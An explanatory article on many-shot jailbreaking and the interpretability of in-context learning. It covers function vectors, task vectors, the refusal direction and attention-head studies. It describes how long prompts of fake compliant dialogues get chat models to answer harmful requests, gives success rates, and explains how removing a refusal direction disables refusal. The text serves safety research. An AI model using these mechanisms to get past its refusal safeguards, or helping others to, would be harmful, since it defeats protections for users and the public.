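# Function vectors and task vectors induced by harmful in-context demonstrations

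## What many-shot jailbreaking is, and two explanations of it

Function vectors and task vectors are internal states of a language model that encode a task the model has picked up from examples in its prompt. Researchers first described both in 2023, using harmless tasks. The vectors became relevant to AI safety through an attack called many-shot jailbreaking. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets such a model to comply anyway. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker fills the prompt with demonstrations, also called shots, and puts the real request at the end. The demonstrations are example questions and answers, written as a dialogue in which an assistant complies with requests it would normally refuse. With enough of them, the model often answers the real request, even though its weights don't change.

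There are two main explanations of why many-shot jailbreaking works. One is that the demonstrations build up a representation of a task, roughly "answer whatever is asked", through the same parts of the model that pick up ordinary tasks from examples, and that this representation outweighs refusal. The other is that a long prompt weakens the signals that trigger a refusal, whatever the prompt contains. The difference matters to developers. If the attack uses the same mechanism as ordinary learning from examples, blocking it may weaken that useful ability. If length alone is the cause, developers need to fix how models handle long prompts, and a filter that searches prompts for harmful examples would not address it.

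### How a transformer reads a prompt

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vector at a position and adds it back, so the vector accumulates information from layer to layer. This vector is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. Refusals and compliant answers usually start with different words, so whether the model refuses depends heavily on the residual stream at that position.

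Only one kind of component moves information between positions: the attention head. Each layer has many heads working in parallel. At a given position, a head computes a score for that position and for every earlier one, and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function:

weight on position j = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

Here sⱼ is the score of position j, and the sum runs over all positions the head can attend to. The head then adds a weighted average of the information at those positions to the residual stream. The weights are positive and sum to one, so a token can gain weight only if other tokens lose it. The dilution explanation depends on this constraint.

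In-context learning is a model's ability to learn a task from demonstrations in its prompt, without any change to its weights. For example, a model shown several English words with their French translations, followed by an English word without one, will usually supply the French. Only attention heads carry information between positions, so anything the model takes from the demonstrations must pass through them to reach the final position. A function vector is the sum of a few such heads' average outputs over prompts for one task. A task vector is the residual-stream state that encodes the task at one layer and position.

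### The attack of 2024 and its power law

Researchers first tried the attack with a handful of demonstrations. Then, during 2023, developers increased the maximum prompt length from around 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) used these longer prompts to raise the number of demonstrations into the hundreds. They mainly targeted Claude 2.0, a 2023 model from Anthropic. They tested four categories of harmful requests, varying the number of demonstrations from 1 to 205 in each. They counted harmful responses with an automatic classifier, which agreed with human labels on about 98% of 2,000 test examples.

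| Demonstrations | Deception | Illegal or regulated goods | Discrimination | Violent or hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39% | 0.00% | 0.78% | 0.00% |
| 8 | 1.17% | 0.00% | 0.78% | 0.39% |
| 32 | 18.36% | 11.72% | 8.20% | 3.91% |
| 128 | 51.17% | 39.84% | 64.45% | 28.91% |
| 205 | 72.66% | 57.42% | 67.58% | 39.06% |

In the deception category, the rate of harmful responses rose from 0.39% with one demonstration to 72.66% with 205. Eight demonstrations had almost no effect in any category, so a safety test with short prompts would have missed the problem. The rate had not levelled off even in prompts of nearly 70,000 tokens. On a separate test of yes/no questions that probe for psychopathic attitudes, about 128 demonstrations were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B give the harmful answers. None of these models is current, so the rates are historical.

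Percentages are a blunt instrument near zero. The deception rate was 0.39% with one, two and four demonstrations, and from those figures alone one would conclude that nothing was happening. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a particular harmful answer, averaged over many requests. Lower values mean a more likely answer. This quantity starts to fall well before harmful answers appear in any number, and it follows a power law in the number of demonstrations n:

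negative log-likelihood = C·n^(−α) + K

The exponent α is the rate at which further demonstrations help the attacker. C sets the starting level. With one demonstration, n^(−α) equals 1, so the negative log-likelihood is C + K. K is the floor that the curve approaches as n grows. When K is zero, the relation is a straight line on logarithmic axes. Its slope is −α, and its intercept is its height at one demonstration.

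In a hypothetical case where K is zero, halving the negative log-likelihood takes four times as many demonstrations if α is 0.5 and sixteen times as many if α is 0.25. Halving it from 10 to 5 multiplies the probability of the answer by about 150. A weak defence raises only the intercept, which forces the attacker to use a longer prompt. If a stronger defence brought α down to zero, further demonstrations would gain the attacker nothing.

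Anil and colleagues found the same kind of law in ordinary in-context learning. When they ran many-shot prompts on question-answering and reasoning tasks unrelated to safety, the negative log-likelihood of the right answers again fell as a power of n. They took this as "some evidence" that the attack and in-context learning share a mechanism. The evidence is fairly weak, as their own theoretical work helps to show. They analysed a simplified model built around induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Two distinct mechanisms in that model both produced power laws, so identifying the mechanism requires looking inside the model as well as at the curve.

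### Where the vulnerability stands

Claude models released after the 2024 work remained vulnerable to the attack. The system card (safety report) that Anthropic released with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 includes a test drawn from the 2024 study. Given many-shot prompts, Claude Opus 4 complied with requests for harmful advice about 25% of the time. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 3 had complied at almost the same rate, so the test showed no clear improvement over more than a year of model releases. Anthropic called the weakness concerning, but added that its protections against the most serious misuse include safeguards separate from the model's own behaviour.

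The difference between 25% and 72.66% does not establish a decline, because success rates also depend on how they are measured. Even within the 2024 study, a separate experiment on defences found an undefended success rate of 61% for deception with the same 205 demonstrations. Differences across studies can be far larger. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, scored eight attacks on three open-weight models using several procedures. The success rate for attacks that used low-resource languages was 96.0% when judged by a keyword search and 2.7% when judged by a language model with stricter instructions. The number of attempts also matters. When they sampled 100 responses to each unchanged request, with no attack, half of the requests produced at least one response that the stricter judge counted as a success.

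As of 2026, safeguards have generally improved, but jailbreaks still work. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models up to Opus 4.6. It describes attackers as being pushed towards more complex methods, the best of which barely reduce the attacked model's ability. The 25% figure from 2025 does not settle how well plain many-shot prompting works on models of that generation.

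### The refusal direction

Both explanations concern what demonstrations do to refusal, so they need an account of what refusal is inside a model. Most later work builds on the account in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they recorded the residual stream on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at the tokens just after the instruction and before the reply. They then subtracted the average harmless state from the average harmful state. The direction of the resulting vector is called the refusal direction.

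A difference of averages might only correlate with refusal, so they tested whether intervening on it changed the models' behavior. First, they removed the component along this direction from the residual stream, at every layer and position, and gave the models 100 harmful instructions. Models that had refused nearly all such requests now complied with many of them. Then they added the vector to the residual stream while the models read 100 harmless instructions, and the models refused them. These results are good evidence that the direction causally affects refusal in these models.

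Later studies complicate the idea of a single refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds a distinct direction for each. The directions for safety-related refusals are closer to one another than to those for other refusals, such as refusals of unclear requests. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews two further findings from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a harmfulness direction from the refusal direction and showed that a model may still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak has stopped it from refusing.

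The main practical finding of the 2024 result has still held up. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, removed one direction from each of four models, and harmful compliance rose sharply in all of them, whatever other refusal features the models had. They also tested six prompt-based jailbreaks, and all six weakened the signal along that direction, by up to 83%. Many-shot jailbreaking was not among the six, and the two explanations differ on whether it works in the same way.

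### The two explanations stated

In the task-representation account, the attention heads that carry ordinary in-context learning extract the pattern shared by the demonstrations, which is that the assistant answers whatever is asked. They write this pattern into the residual stream at the final position, as they would for a task such as translation. There it raises the probability of a compliant opening, while the refusal direction raises the probability of a refusal. More demonstrations strengthen the task representation until its effect outweighs that of the refusal direction, which can happen even if the refusal signal does not shrink. This account is narrower than the hypothesis of Anil and colleagues, who proposed a link with in-context learning in general and did not name the heads or states involved.

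One of their experiments fits the account well. They kept the final request in the deception category and changed the source of the demonstrations. The attack failed when all the demonstrations came from the discrimination category, but when they came from every category except deception, it worked about as well as with deception demonstrations. A model that infers a task from examples should behave this way, since varied examples suggest a more general rule than examples that all fit one narrow task. The prompts being compared had equal numbers of demonstrations, so length cannot explain the difference.

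Passive dilution needs no task at all, only the softmax. Suppose that a prompt contains m safety-relevant tokens, such as the words that make the final request recognisably harmful, and L other tokens. Suppose also that some head feeds the refusal signal, and that it scores each safety-relevant token higher than each other token by a gap Δ. The safety-relevant tokens then receive this share of the head's attention:

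share = m·e^Δ / (m·e^Δ + L) = 1 / (1 + (L/m)·e^(−Δ))

If m = 10 and Δ = 4, each safety-relevant token gets about 55 times the weight of any other token. With 500 other tokens in the prompt, the safety-relevant ones get 52% of the attention. With 5,000 they get 9.8%, and with 50,000 they get 1.1%. If the other tokens contribute nothing to refusal, the head's contribution to the refusal direction shrinks in the same proportion. In long prompts, the safety-relevant tokens' share of attention falls roughly as 1/L, which is a power law, so the power law in the attack results does not rule out dilution either.

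The arithmetic is sound, but it makes two questionable assumptions. The first is that the gap Δ stays fixed. If Δ grew by ln 100, or about 4.6, it would fully cancel a hundredfold increase in length, and a model trained on long documents may well have learned to sharpen its attention in this way. The second is that m stays fixed. Harmful demonstrations are full of words that ought to trigger refusal, and if the head responds to those words too, m grows along with L and the share barely falls. A strict reading of dilution therefore implies that harmless filler should weaken refusal at least as much as harmful demonstrations of the same length.

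That odd implication has some support. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested open models from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families, all released in 2024, on 50 clearly harmful requests with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. When they filled the same length with either a few long demonstrations or many short ones, success tracked length more closely than the number of demonstrations. Harmless questions and answers worked about as well as harmful ones, and better in the Llama models, and so did meaningless text. The result for harmless demonstrations is not decisive against the task-representation account, since they too show an assistant that answers every question. The account has the most trouble explaining the result for meaningless text, which doesn't show an assistant answering questions.

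Several features of the study limit its support for the dilution explanation. Most of the runs put an adversarial instruction before the filler, so the filler may have strengthened a jailbreak that was already in the prompt. With a neutral instruction, the models mostly resisted until the prompt neared its maximum length. Attack success also rose, fell and rose again as prompts grew longer, whereas the attention share in the formula only falls. Kim and colleagues found the opposite pattern in a Llama 3.1 model that had not yet had instruction training, where harmful demonstrations raised harmful compliance and harmless ones did not. The formula does not explain why training would reverse the effect of content.

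The two explanations are compatible, since a long harmful prompt could both build a task representation and reduce attention to the request. An experiment that measures how much each contributes has to change one property of the prompt or the model and hold the others fixed. If shuffling the demonstrations changes nothing, order is the least informative of the four properties below, because both explanations allow for that result. Model size also needs care, because Anil and colleagues found larger exponents in larger models, which a later section examines.

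| What varies | Task-representation account | Passive dilution |
|---|---|---|
| Length, with the same number of demonstrations | Little effect, since padding teaches no task | More compliance as the prompt grows |
| Content, at the same length | Demonstrations of compliance raise compliance; refusals and meaningless text do not | No effect, or less compliance after harmful text than after filler |
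| Order of the same demonstrations | No effect if heads average them evenly; a larger role for late ones if heads favour recent text | No effect, since m and L stay the same |
| Model size | Fewer demonstrations needed where larger models learn faster from examples | No definite prediction; larger models resist better if their attention is sharper |

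## How function vectors and task vectors were found

The task-representation account is based on work from 2023 with harmless tasks, such as giving a word's opposite or a country's capital. Two groups, neither of which studied refusal, independently showed that moving the internal state that encodes a task into another prompt makes the model do the task there too.

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) began with a crude test. They gave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, many prompts that demonstrated antonyms, and averaged the layer 12 residual stream at the last token of each prompt. When they added this average to the residual stream while the model read a single word with no demonstrations, GPT-J produced the antonym 24.3% of the time. The average evidently carried some information about the task, but it also carried everything else the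 prompts had in common, such as their format. Todd and colleagues therefore looked for the components that supplied the task information, and searched only the attention heads because only these move information from the demonstrations to the final position.

### The causal score of a head

The search uses clean and shuffled prompts. In a clean prompt, every demonstration pairs a question with its correct answer. In a shuffled prompt, the researchers reassign the answers at random, which keeps the words and format but removes the rule linking questions to answers.

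For each head h and each task, they first average the head's output at the final token over N clean prompts p₁, …, p_N that the model answers correctly:

āₕ = (1/N) Σᵢ aₕ(pᵢ)

They then run the model on a shuffled prompt and record the probability of the right answer. They run it again on the same prompt, but this time they replace the output of one head with its clean average and leave the other heads alone. The head's causal score on that prompt is the rise in probability:

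score(h) = P(right answer | shuffled prompt, head h set to āₕ) − P(right answer | shuffled prompt)

Averaging these scores over many prompts and tasks gives a ranking of all the heads. A high score means that the head's average output restores information the shuffled prompt lacks. This information is unlikely to be the answer itself, because the clean prompts end in many different questions and the average mixes their answers.

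The highest-scoring heads in GPT-J sit mostly in the early-middle layers, and from the final token they attend mainly to the answers in the demonstrations. Todd and colleagues kept the best 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads. In the largest model, Llama 2 70B, they kept 100 of 5,120. The function vector v for a task is the sum of the chosen heads' clean averages:

v = Σ āₕ, over the chosen heads

The researchers use the same heads for every task, and only the heads' average outputs differ between tasks. They add the vector to the residual stream at the final token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers.

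This example applies the procedure to the country-to-capital task, using invented numbers and a three-head model. The two shuffled prompts pair countries with the wrong capitals. The final query is Egypt in one and Kenya in the other.

| Head replaced | Probability of "Cairo" | Probability of "Nairobi" | Causal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.06 | |
| A | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
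| C | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

Head A raises the two probabilities by 0.24 and 0.16, so its score is their average, 0.20. The function vector uses heads A and C but not B. Suppose the residual stream holds only two numbers, and the clean averages are (2, 1) for A and (1, −0.5) for C. The function vector is their sum, (3, 0.5). When the model processes "Peru" with no demonstrations, adding the vector changes its state at the chosen layer from (0.5, 1) to (3.5, 1.5). The later layers work from the new state, and the probability of "Lima" rises from, say, 0.03 to 0.60. The vector contains nothing about Peru, whose capital was already stored in the model, and only supplies the information that the task is to name a capital.

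### What function vectors could do

Todd and colleagues tested five models released between 2021 and 2023, with 6 to 70 billion parameters, on more than 40 tasks. The table gives average accuracy on six of these tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, capitals, English to French, past tense and plurals.

| Model | Shuffled demonstrations | Same, with function vector | No demonstrations | Same, with function vector |
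|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These figures cover only questions that the model answers correctly after ten clean demonstrations, so with the vector alone, GPT-J answered 57.5% of the questions it could answer with demonstrations. Averaging the whole residual stream reached 9.5% in the same setting, so most of the gain came from choosing the heads by causal score. Results varied considerably by task, and in one comparison the function vector reached 83.2% on capitals and 19.7% on the past tense.

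A function vector usually carries more information than a list of likely answer words. When Todd and colleagues converted the vectors into probabilities over the vocabulary, the top words for the capitals task were capital cities. They then built substitute vectors that matched only the 100 most likely words. The capitals substitute still scored 58.1%, but the antonyms substitute scored 4.8%, compared with 48.2% for the original vector. A vector taken from harmful demonstrations might still only raise the probability of the words that open a compliant reply.

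The vectors also worked outside the format that produced them. In five ordinary sentence templates, the antonym vector made GPT-J give the antonym 46% to 68% of the time, compared with less than 3% without it. With the English-to-French vector, the model sometimes went on to translate the rest of the sentence, although the demonstrations had contained only single words. A vector can therefore induce a broader behaviour than the one demonstrated. The task-representation account relies on this to explain how demonstrations on one harmful subject could produce compliance on another.

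Later work has examined whether the causal score finds the right heads. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) compares the heads this score selects with heads whose output represents a concept in the same way in open-ended and multiple-choice questions. The top 20 heads of each kind barely overlapped. Moving activations from one format to the other still identified the function-vector heads as the ones that drive the task, which supports the causal ranking, but the state it finds is partly tied to format. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) instead ranks heads by how far their output on task prompts departs from their expected output on general text. It also builds the vector from these departures, which leaves out what the heads would have written anyway.

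### Task vectors: compressing and applying

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, started from a hypothesis about the order of events. In their view, the model's early layers compress the demonstrations S into a vector θ, and the later layers apply θ to the question x. If T is the full model, A the compressing stage and f the applying stage, the hypothesis is

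T([S, x]) = f(x; θ), with θ = A(S)

The two stages are hard to separate in an ordinary run. The early layers process the question as well as the demonstrations, so the state they build may depend on the question, and the later layers can still attend to the demonstrations. Hendel and colleagues dealt with both problems by running the model twice. In the first run, they put a dummy question after the demonstrations and saved the residual stream at the last token after layer L as the task vector. In the second run, they gave the model only the real question and replaced the last token's state at layer L with the task vector. The demonstrations could therefore affect the second run only through that vector.

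They ran this test on 18 tasks with seven models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. They chose the layer L separately on development data, and the best layer was always an intermediate one. The second run kept about 80–90% of the accuracy that full demonstrations gave, while the models without demonstrations or a task vector reached 10–20%. In LLaMA 13B, for example, accuracy on capitals was 17% with neither, 84% with the task vector and 86% with the demonstrations. For naming the previous letter of the alphabet, the same three accuracies were lower, at 5%, 34% and 50%.

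In a further experiment, they left demonstrations of one task in the prompt and inserted the task vector of another. With demonstrations of "next letter" and the vector for "to uppercase", the model gave the uppercase letter 77% of the time. Across three such pairs, it performed the vector's task in 77% to 95% of cases. Of the 2023 results, this is the closest to showing one influence outweighing another. It is a weak analogy for jailbreaking, however, because inserting the vector overwrites the state and removes whatever it held before. Doing the same to a chat model that was about to refuse would delete the refusal signal at that position along with everything else, so compliance would be little evidence of the task representation's strength.

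The two methods therefore produce different objects, though many later works treat them together. (The name "task vector" also belongs to an older object, a difference between two sets of model weights, from which Hendel and colleagues borrowed it.)

| | Function vector | Task vector |
|---|---|---|
| Made from | Average outputs of selected heads, summed | The whole residual stream at one layer |
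| Identifies the heads involved | Yes | No |
| Insertion | Added to the existing state | Overwrites the existing state |

*Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) compared function vectors and task vectors in GPT-J and Qwen3-4B. Task vectors tended to work better at later layers. One explanation Yanaka and Yamamoto offer is that overwriting activations with a task vector can undo what earlier layers have computed, whereas adding a function vector can't. The function vector is better for studying harmful compliance because it identifies particular heads and leaves in place any refusal signal it has to compete with.

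### When one vector is not enough

The 2023 experiments mostly used tasks with one-word answers and a fixed rule from input to output. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) give a mathematical reason why a single vector should fail on some slightly more complex tasks. They propose that an inserted task vector acts like one demonstration that combines all the original ones. In a simplified transformer without the softmax, the model uses demonstrations to estimate a matrix W that turns question vectors into answer vectors. A single demonstration with question a and answer b gives W = b·aᵀ, so every output is a multiple of b.

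Some tasks run in both directions, such as changing each letter to the opposite case. For these, the matrix must satisfy both y = Wx and x = Wy. Since all its outputs lie along one line, y = c·x for some number c, and x = c·y. Then c² = 1, so y is either x or −x. One vector can therefore handle copying, and perhaps antonyms if their vectors point in opposite directions, but no other two-way task.

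Llama-7B behaved much as the derivation predicts. With a task vector, it scored 91% on converting letters to uppercase and 99% on converting them to lowercase. On the mixed task, it scored 100% with ordinary demonstrations but only 55% with a task vector. Accuracy on antonyms fell less, from 83% with demonstrations to 73% with a task vector. Inserting several vectors instead of one helped only slightly, raising accuracy from 70.4% to 72.5% on two-way tasks in Llama-13B with four demonstrations in the prompt.

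Inserted vectors also work less well for longer answers. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, tested Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. When the task was a chain of different operations on successive words, the inserted vector supported only the first operation. Even when the operation stayed the same, the effect often faded over the course of the answer. Yanaka and Yamamoto found a similar contrast in negation tasks. Vectors for picking out the negating word in a sentence reached about 90% accuracy in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B, while vectors for marking which part of the sentence the negation affects reached between 0% and 50%. The models had answered all these test questions correctly when given ten demonstrations, so the limitation was in the single vector rather than the models' ability.

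A jailbroken reply may run to hundreds of words, far longer than any output in these tests. The length matters less if the vector only has to start the reply, since a model that has begun to comply can continue from its own words, but the fading effect is a problem if the vector has to act throughout. Todd and colleagues avoided this problem in their sentence tests by adding the function vector again at every new token.

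### Instructions and demonstrations

People can also specify a task in words. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, asked whether "name the capital of this country" produces the same vector as a list of countries and capitals. They adapted the causal score by replacing the shuffled prompts with ones whose instructions had no information about the task, such as unrelated text of similar length and probability. The resulting instruction vectors raised accuracy without demonstrations, from below 20% to above 50% in the best models.

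The two vectors came from mostly different heads. Of the top 20 heads for each kind of prompt, seven were shared in Llama 3.2 3B and four in Llama 3.1 8B. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either one, but in some cases adding the same vector twice did about as well, so part of the gain came from the stronger intervention. Davidson and colleagues tested a limited set of simple tasks, and they acknowledge that another method might find a shared representation that theirs missed.

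For jailbreaks, this suggests that attacks by instruction and attacks by demonstration could induce compliance through different heads. A monitor that tracks only one set of heads might then miss the other kind of attack. Davidson and colleagues expect that tasks presented adversarially in a prompt will be difficult to monitor. They also found that instruction vectors depend on post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, while the heads that respond to demonstrations looked much the same before and after it. If that holds for harmful tasks, ordinary post-training may do little to change how demonstrations affect behaviour. None of their tasks involved refusal, so this remains a conjecture.

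### What happens as demonstrations accumulate

Studies in this area typically used ten demonstrations, whereas many-shot jailbreaking needs dozens or hundreds. Li and colleagues varied the number from 0 to 32. On 12 of 14 simple tasks, task vectors taken after more demonstrations worked better, and their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's. On the other two, which involved counting colours or fruits, the model kept improving, but the vector recovered less than half of the model's accuracy at 32 demonstrations. A model can evidently learn from examples without storing the result in one place. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) took task vectors from prompts with 60 demonstrations, again for simple operations with short answers, so the method can still work with more than ten.

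Li and colleagues found states that could transfer the task almost only at the token just before an answer, so the vectors do not build up steadily along the prompt. But once the prompt contained a full example, a simple classifier could identify the task from nearly any formatting token. Identifying a task from a model's activations is therefore weaker evidence than using them to make the model perform it. In a chat model, the place to look for a compliance vector would be just before the reply begins, where Arditi and colleagues also measured the refusal direction.

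A function vector appears to be close to a linear combination of parts contributed by each demonstration, according to *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026). This isn't guaranteed, because removing one demonstration can change how the heads distribute their attention over the rest. Unambiguous demonstrations received more attention than ambiguous ones.

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *From Compression to Expansion*, tested a 7-billion-parameter model on letter and list tasks and found that the average task vector approached a limit as the number of demonstrations, K, grew. Both its distance from that limit and the variance between prompts for the same task shrank roughly as 1/K. Errors in late demonstrations did more damage than errors in early ones, which fits the table in the previous section only if the heads favour recent text.

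The 1/K rate is hard to reconcile with the attack results. If the distance remaining after one demonstration falls as 1/K, only about 3% remains at 32 demonstrations. Yet Claude 2.0's rate of harmful responses in the deception category roughly quadrupled between 32 and 205 demonstrations. Perhaps a small further change has a large effect once compliance and refusal are almost in balance, or perhaps a task that training has made improbable needs far more demonstrations to form than a letter task. Dilution could also contribute in long prompts. A simplified model described later, in which one head averages the demonstrations, makes the first two possibilities more precise.

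A task vector is the model's whole state at one position, so its length also reflects much that is unrelated to the task. This makes length an unreliable measure of the task's strength. Li and colleagues found that task vectors tended to get shorter with more demonstrations in Gemma 3, but got longer in some Qwen3 models.

### Why "comply with anything" differs from "give the antonym"

Without demonstrations, the word "hot" doesn't indicate that the user wants "cold", so the function vector supplies the missing rule. A harmful request already states what the user wants, and the model may well be able to answer but is trained to refuse. A compliance vector would only have to shift the model from refusing to answering, which is in one respect easier than giving antonyms. The limit that Dong and colleagues derived need not apply, because the vector doesn't have to compute a different answer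 for each request.

The compliance task is harder to study in other ways. Shuffling the answers destroys the antonym task, but shuffling the answers among harmful demonstrations still leaves a prompt in which the assistant never refuses. The contrast prompts would need to contain refusals, and then an attention head might score highly because it responds to refusals and not because it carries a task. Researchers also can't track the probability of a single right answer, because many different openings count as compliance. Some replies that begin by complying also refuse a sentence later.

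The 2023 models were raw text predictors with little or no training to refuse, so their function vectors had no trained behaviour to overcome. In a chat model, removing the refusal direction is enough to produce compliance without demonstrations, so a vector that makes the model comply might be the refusal direction with its sign reversed. Researchers can test this by removing the vector's component along the refusal direction and seeing whether the vector still works, or by checking whether it comes from the same attention heads that carry antonyms and capitals.

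*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) offers a usable standard for deciding whether a task vector has formed, which is that inserting it works about as well as giving the demonstrations and better than a prompt without them. To meet this standard for jailbreaking, a vector inserted into a prompt short enough to rule out dilution would have to make the model comply with new harmful requests about as often as the full many-shot prompt does.

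## Induction heads and function-vector heads compared in twelve models

The task-representation account's predictions depend on which attention heads are responsible for ordinary in-context learning. Many researchers took induction heads to be the main mechanism, and function-vector heads are a newer candidate. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared the two kinds in 12 models and found that performance on tasks learned from demonstrations depends mainly on function-vector heads.

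### The induction circuit

An induction head continues a sequence that has already appeared in the prompt. Suppose the prompt is a string of random words, "lamp river seven lamp". Two heads in different layers work together to predict "river":

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it, and copies that token's identity into the residual stream. The position of "river" now records that the token before it was "lamp".
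2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, the second "lamp", with this record at every earlier position. The position of "river" matches, so it gets a high score and most of the attention weight.
3. The induction head copies "river" from that position into the residual stream at the second "lamp", which makes "river" more likely as the next token.

If the prompt continues with "river", the same steps predict "seven". The rule works for any sequence of tokens, including ones that never occurred in training. The mechanism normally needs at least two layers, because the induction head uses the previous-token head's output.

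Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined induction heads by behaviour. When the prompt repeats a random sequence, the head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token and make the model more likely to predict it. The definition covers any circuit that does this, and in GPT-2 they saw evidence of a second version that relies on token positions.

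### What the 2022 work claimed

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They used "in-context learning" in a broader sense than learning a task from demonstrations. They meant that a model predicts tokens late in a text better than early ones, and they measured this with the loss, which is the negative log-likelihood of the token that actually comes next. Yin and Steinhardt later named the measure the token-loss difference:

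token-loss difference = average loss at token 50 − average loss at token 500

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, the difference in loss between positions 50 and 500 rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 during a short period early in training, when induction heads also formed. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. One-layer models, which cannot build the usual induction circuit, showed the rise only when the researchers changed the architecture so that a single layer could match on the preceding token. In small models, removing the induction heads after training greatly reduced the difference.

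Some of these induction heads did more than copy, so they could help with tasks whose answer is not a literal repetition. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one head that passed the random-sequence test also attended to the matching words in a translation. Another put about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the right category in an invented classification task.

Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as "Strong, Causal" for small attention-only models, but "Medium, Correlational" for large models. They had not removed heads from their full-scale models, and they warned that other mechanisms might form in the same period of training and produce some of the improvement. Their evidence therefore does not establish induction heads as the mechanism of in-context learning in large models.

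### Two scores for every head

Yin and Steinhardt studied seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B. These models were released between 2019 and 2023 and have 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every attention head an induction score and a function-vector score, the causal score that Todd and colleagues introduced.

For the induction score, the model reads 50 random tokens, r₁ to r₅₀, and then the same 50 again. When it reaches the second occurrence of a token, an induction head should attend to whatever followed the first occurrence. The score is the share of the head's attention that goes to these positions:

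induction score = Σᵢ a(rᵢ′ → rᵢ₊₁) / total attention

Here rᵢ′ is the second occurrence of token i, and a(rᵢ′ → rᵢ₊₁) is the attention weight from there to the token after the first occurrence. Yin and Steinhardt averaged the score over 1,000 random sequences. The score is close to 1 for a head that always attends to the expected token and close to 0 for one that spreads its attention evenly.

They then took the top 2% of heads on each score, which is about 20 of the 1,024 heads in Pythia 6.9B. No head was in both groups in seven of the 12 models, and the overlap was between 5% and 15% in the other five. Function-vector heads tended to be in slightly deeper layers than induction heads.

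The two scores are nonetheless correlated. In most models, the top function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile by induction score, and the top induction heads ranked about as high by function-vector score. This makes it harder to remove only one kind of head, because heads removed for their induction score may also carry task information.

### Removing heads, with and without exclusion

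Yin and Steinhardt used 45 tasks, 26 to calculate the function-vector scores and the other 19 to test the effect of removing heads. Each test prompt had ten demonstrations. To remove a head, they replaced its output with its average output over all the tasks. This method, called mean ablation, keeps the head's typical contribution but discards information specific to the current prompt. Setting the output to zero instead can put later layers into states that don't normally occur, although the findings also held with that method.

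The researchers removed between 1% and 20% of the heads and compared the results with removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads, especially in larger models, but removing induction heads still reduced it more than removing random ones. As they removed more heads, the effects of removing function-vector and induction heads converged, and the two sets overlapped more.

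Ablation with exclusion handles the overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads by skipping any head in the top 2% of the other kind. Suppose a model has 100 heads, and its top two function-vector heads are B and F. If the ranking by induction score starts A, B, C, D, then ablating three induction heads with exclusion removes A, C and D.

In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads while protecting the top function-vector heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while protecting the top induction heads still reduced accuracy greatly, and the gap between the two effects widened with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, removing either kind of head had a similar effect. Much of the apparent importance of induction heads in the first experiment therefore came from heads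 that scored high on both measures.

The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because researchers select and test them on tasks with demonstrations but select induction heads by where they attend in random text. Using separate tasks for selection and testing reduces this bias, but the tasks are still similar. The exclusion creates a bias in the opposite direction, because it protects only the top 2% of heads by function-vector score. Removing 20% of heads by induction score can therefore still remove some moderately strong function-vector heads. That would make induction heads look more important, but they still mattered little in larger models.

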